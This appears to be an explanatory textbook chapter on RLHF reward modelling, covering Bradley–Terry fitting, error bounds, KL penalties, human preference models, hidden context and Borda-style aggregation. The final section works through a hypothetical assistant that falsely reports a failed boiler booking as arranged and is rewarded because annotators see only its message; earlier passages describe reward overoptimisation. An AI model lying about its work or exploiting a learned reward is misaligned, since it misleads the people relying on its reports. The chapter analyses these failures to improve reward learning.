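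Engineers train language models on human comparisons using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They start with a language model that has already learned to predict text. They then use people's comparisons of replies to fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that score highly. For example, an engineer could train the household assistant by asking people to compare its dinner suggestions or its letters to the plumber.

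The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The model assumes that people prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time if A's reward r is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. This is the Boltzmann model for two options with β = 1, so a wrong assumption about the teacher can mislead a reward model in the same ways. To fit the model, the engineer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

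### What is provable if people follow the formula

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that people follow the formula and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In a language model, the features usually come from the model itself, with its last layer removed. After n comparisons, the error in the fitted weights is, with probability 1 − δ, at most about

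C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ² × n))

where C is a constant. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The number γ shrinks quickly as the largest possible reward grows. If that limit rises from 1 to 5, the same bound takes about 870 times as many comparisons. When two rewards are far apart, people choose the better reply almost every time, so their choices reveal little about the size of the difference.

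Under this bound, an error in a feature's weight counts only to the extent that the compared replies differed in that feature. If both replies in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness can be very wrong without adding to the error. A language model trained to maximise the fitted reward may then write replies unlike any that people compared.

Suppose people have compared a stew with a curry thousands of times, but only one person has compared the stew with a soup. The stew is the best of the three, and the soup's true reward is 0.5 lower, so the soup has a 38% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, its fitted reward rises as high as the engineer's limits allow, because it has never lost. The assistant then suggests soup every evening, losing 0.5 in reward each time. The expected loss is therefore about 0.19 per evening, and more comparisons of stew and curry will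 not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a policy that always picks the reply with the highest fitted reward can lose at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the engineer collects. In their example there are four possible replies, and the data include one pair of them only once.

Their remedy is pessimism like Cohen and Hutter's, but about the reward. The learner judges each policy by the worst weights within the error bound. The data don't rule out a very low reward for the soup, so the assistant suggests the stew. The loss is then at most the error bound multiplied by a second number, which is large if the comparisons hardly cover the features of the best replies. The data therefore have to cover what an ideal model would write, but not everything a model might write. An engineer content to match some other policy can substitute it for the ideal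 one, and the bound then limits how far the learner falls short of it. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Zhu and colleagues extend the results to rankings of several replies and to tasks with many steps. They show that an engineer can split each ranking into pairs, as the makers of one early chatbot model did, although this uses the data less efficiently. They also suggest asking people to compare the pairs whose differences the existing data cover worst, which in the example would mean asking about the soup again.

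An engineer cannot run the pessimistic calculation directly when the whole reward model is a neural network. Companies instead penalise the language model for moving away from its original version. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis gives a reason for this penalty, but their theorem does not cover it.

### Small average errors and large losses

Engineers often judge a reward model by its average error on replies like those in its training data, but a low average error does not guarantee that the trained assistant will give good replies. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 replies in the comparisons are worth 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. The remaining reply is worth 0, but the model scores it 1.1. The average error is only 0.0011. Yet the trained assistant may always give the bad reply, because it has the highest score, even though it is worth 1 less than any other reply.

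Average error does bound regret if the assistant's replies stay close to the data. If the assistant gives no reply more than 10 times as often as that reply appeared in the comparisons, the average error on the assistant's own replies is at most 10 × 0.0011 = 0.011. Its regret is then at most 0.022 compared with the best policy that obeys the same limit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 obeys this limit if the comparisons contain replies in the same proportions as the trusted behaviour.

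The usual penalty, c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, is weaker because it limits an average over replies instead of each reply separately. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(score / c), then rescales the results to sum to 1. The assistant then gives the bad reply about 0.3% of the time with c = 0.1 and about 96% of the time with c = 0.01. If the reward model overrates the bad reply by 2 instead of 1.1, the assistant gives it about 96% of the time even with c = 0.1, although the average error is still only 0.002. To guarantee that a value of c is safe, the engineer would need to know how much the reward model can overrate a reply that hardly anyone has compared.

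Something like this happens in practice. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that the true reward rises and then falls as a model trains against a learned reward.

### What people compare when they watch an assistant at work

People can compare recorded clips of an assistant doing a job, as well as single replies. The usual method assumes that people add up the reward earned in each clip and choose between the two totals according to the Bradley–Terry formula. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how much worse its actions are than the best ones available.

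Suppose two clips begin in the same kitchen. In the first, the assistant wipes the counter while a pan overheats on the hob. This earns a reward of 2, and the most it can earn afterwards is 3. In the second, the assistant turns off the hob, which earns 0, and the most it can earn afterwards is 8. If people compare the clips by summed reward, the first is better by 2, and they should prefer it 88% of the time. If they compare by regret, the second is better by (0 + 8) − (2 + 3) = 3, and they should prefer it 95% of the time. If people do choose by regret, a learner that assumes summed reward will conclude that turning off the hob earns 3 more than wiping the counter, when it earns 2 less.

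To find out which rule describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Driving a van to its destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After the team removed those who had misunderstood the game, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

The team scored each rule by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to people's answers, so lower is better. Guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62, equivalent to giving each answer a typical probability of about 54%, and regret scored 0.57, equivalent to about 57%. Regret clearly did better, but neither rule predicted people well. Some of the answers were "no preference", on which no rule can beat guessing, so the scores make both rules look somewhat worse than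 they are.

Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited comparisons always determine which policies are best if people judge by regret, but not always if they judge by summed reward. Suppose an assistant can play safe for 0 or take an even chance of winning w or losing 10. People who compare totals and never make mistakes will prefer a win to playing safe, and playing safe to a loss, whether w is 9 or 11. Yet the gamble is worth taking only if w is above 10. If people sometimes made mistakes, as in the Boltzmann model, their error rates would show how far apart the options are. If people judge by summed reward, comparing equally long clips also cannot reveal a constant added to every step's reward, though that constant can change which policy is best when a job can end early.

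When the team learned reward functions from the participants' answers, both rules led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more. With fewer answers, the regret rule succeeded more often, even though the team had collected part of the data only to improve the summed-reward rule's results. However, the regret rule assumes that people can recognise the best action when they see it, which an owner who knows nothing about boilers cannot do when watching a repair.

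The choice between the two rules currently matters less for chatbots, because most training treats a whole reply as one step, which largely removes the difference. The choice will matter more when people compare long conversations or tasks that take an assistant many steps.

### Training people to fit the formula

If people don't follow the formula, an engineer can look for a better formula or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried the second approach with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They wanted to change how people use their reward functions to compare clips, without changing the reward functions themselves.

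In the first experiment, some participants saw each clip's summed reward or regret while choosing. An engineer could not do this in a real house, because it requires knowing the true reward function. In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised with feedback and then chose without help. In a follow-up, participants learned in the delivery game but were tested in a space game with different rewards. The last experiment changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices based on summed reward, the team asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage choices based on regret, they asked which path reflected "better decision-making".

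The table shows the share of choices each rule predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for people the team had steered towards that rule.

| | Summed reward: control | Summed reward: steered | Regret: control | Regret: steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
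| Changing the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Ten points is a large gain from a change of wording that takes no extra effort. The approach suits an engineer who has to give a guarantee, because it brings the theorem's assumption closer to the truth and lets the engineer measure the improvement in a game with known rewards. Except in the experiment that changed only the question, people who learned one rule either matched it much better than the control group did or already matched it fairly well.

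A better fit did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to use summed reward in the delivery game followed that rule much more closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to summed-reward comparisons, which can leave the best policy undetermined. In the space game, training people to use regret did not improve the fit but led to better reward functions. Engineers therefore need to test the learned reward function as well as the fit.

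The groups were also small, with nine or ten people in each, except in the first experiment. In the same-game training experiment, the team removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the summed-reward group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. The people who remained in each group may therefore have differed in more than their training.

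A more basic objection is that people may not believe in the rule they learn. People who had learned summed reward rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. They could still apply a rule they doubted in the game, because the researchers had told them what every coin and sheep was worth. An owner comparing two clips of the kitchen has no list of values to work from. To ignore what happens after the clip ends, the owner would have to separate the value of a clean counter from the danger of a hot pan. They may never have done this before, so training could make their answers more consistent without making them more accurate.

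### Annotators and what they know

Annotators, the people paid to compare replies, also depart from the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues review several recent findings. In experiments from 2024 and 2025, Lauren Treiman and colleagues found that people often change their answers when they believe the answers will train an AI system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm. Maarten Buyl and colleagues reported in 2025 that annotators have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as "helpful" and "harmless", and that their judgements often differ. A 2026 paper by Samantha D'Alonzo, Frauke Kreuter and Serena Booth treats collecting comparisons as a form of survey design, in which wording and layout influence the answers.

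These findings do not show how often an annotator would give the same answer twice. Even consistent answers would not show that annotators understand their own preferences, since people in choice-blindness experiments defended answers they had never given. Inattention is also a problem. In the experiment that changed only the question, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to remove 33 of 60 participants, even though all of them had just learned the rules of the game.

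Even careful annotators can mislead a reward model if their answers depend on information the model does not receive. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. It may be the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, their mood or the day of the week.

Suppose an owner likes nut cake better than plain cake by 1 unit on 60% of occasions. On the other 40%, an allergic nephew is visiting, and plain cake is better by 10 units. The owner always picks the better cake, but the data do not record whether the nephew was there. Nut cake wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Averaged over all occasions, however, plain cake is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units, so an assistant that always serves nut cake does worse by that amount per occasion than one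 that always serves plain.

An owner who made mistakes would have been easier to learn from. If the owner followed the Bradley–Terry formula on each occasion, they would choose nut cake on only 73% of ordinary occasions and almost never when the nephew came. Nut cake would then win about 44% of comparisons, and the reward model would correctly score plain cake higher, but only by about 0.25, which greatly understates the danger.

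More data cannot solve the problem in general. If the nephew only disliked nuts, so that plain cake was better by just 0.1 when he came, an owner who never made mistakes would give the same answers as if the nephew were allergic. But nut cake would then be better on average, by 0.6 against 0.04. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone will in some cases rank options differently from their average value, even with unlimited data. They also give a condition under which the ranking is correct, roughly that the hidden context shifts every option's value independently and in the same random way. The nephew's allergy violates this condition because it affects one cake far more than the other.

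### Votes that nobody meant to cast

When the hidden context is the annotator's identity, fitting a reward model combines annotators' preferences as a voting rule would. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare randomly chosen pairs, the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons an option wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that this rule can fail to rank an option first even when a majority prefers it to each of the others.

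For example, suppose 60% of people rank stew first, curry second and soup last, while 40% rank curry first, soup second and stew last. Stew beats each of the other dishes by 60% to 40%, so its average is 60%. But curry beats soup every time and stew 40% of the time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore gives curry the highest reward. If the engineer had left soup out, stew would have won, even though nobody ranked soup first.

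The stew lovers could also change the result by lying. If they claimed to prefer soup to curry, curry's average would drop to 40% and soup's would rise to 50%, so stew would win with 60%. A bound that assumes annotators report their real preferences does not hold if annotators know that lying can help them and care about the outcome.

One might prefer the reward model to maximise average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so it learns to leave the grant out. This helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students a great deal. Maximising the average would correct this, but it requires a common scale for different people's rewards, which comparisons do not provide. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that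 catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The scale is less of a problem with a single owner and a visiting nephew, because the same person judges both kinds of occasion.

They propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible values instead of one number. They tested it on a public set of comparisons in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, with no label telling the model which was which. The replies explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% and 77% when the team used each half alone. An engineer can treat a low figure as a warning that something hidden affects the annotators' judgments.

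The range can also be used to score replies more cautiously. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one 25.1% of the time. A version of the new model that judged each reply by the bottom 1% of its range did so 13.4% of the time, and its agreement with annotators about helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%. These figures are for reward models alone, since the team did not train a chatbot with them. The method does not solve the cake example either. If the data contain only those two cakes and a 60–40 split, they show that something is missing but not which cake is dangerous, so it would be more useful to ask the owner who is coming to tea.

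### Judges who see only part of what happened

In the cake example, the reward model lacked information that the owner had. The opposite problem arises when the assistant has information that the annotators lack. Suppose an owner asks the assistant to book a boiler service, and the booking fails. The assistant can admit this, which is worth 0, or claim that everything is arranged, which is worth −2 because the boiler breaks down in January. A real booking is worth 1. The annotators read only the assistant's message.

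If annotators believe the false claim, they value it at 1 and prefer it to the admission 73% of the time. The reward model then overrates the false claim by 3, and further comparisons make this wrong estimate more certain. The annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so a bound on the fitted reward still holds, but it applies to how good a reply looks to them.

Suspicious annotators cause a different problem. If they know that 40% of such claims are false, they value a claim of success at 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 and slightly prefer an admission of failure. But an honest report of a real booking reads the same as a false one, so it also scores −0.2, and the assistant scores better if it never books the service and admits that it didn't.

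The learner could try to correct for what annotators believe, but this alone would give it only an average of two unknown values, that of a real booking and that of a false claim. It could separate the two values if other annotators judged a set of claims with a different, known share of false ones. It is simpler to attach the plumber's confirmation to each message, so that annotators can tell a real booking from a false claim. Otherwise the engineer has to keep checking what annotators believe, because training changes how often the assistant lies. Annotators who correctly expected 40% of claims to be false last year may be badly wrong about the model trained on their answers.
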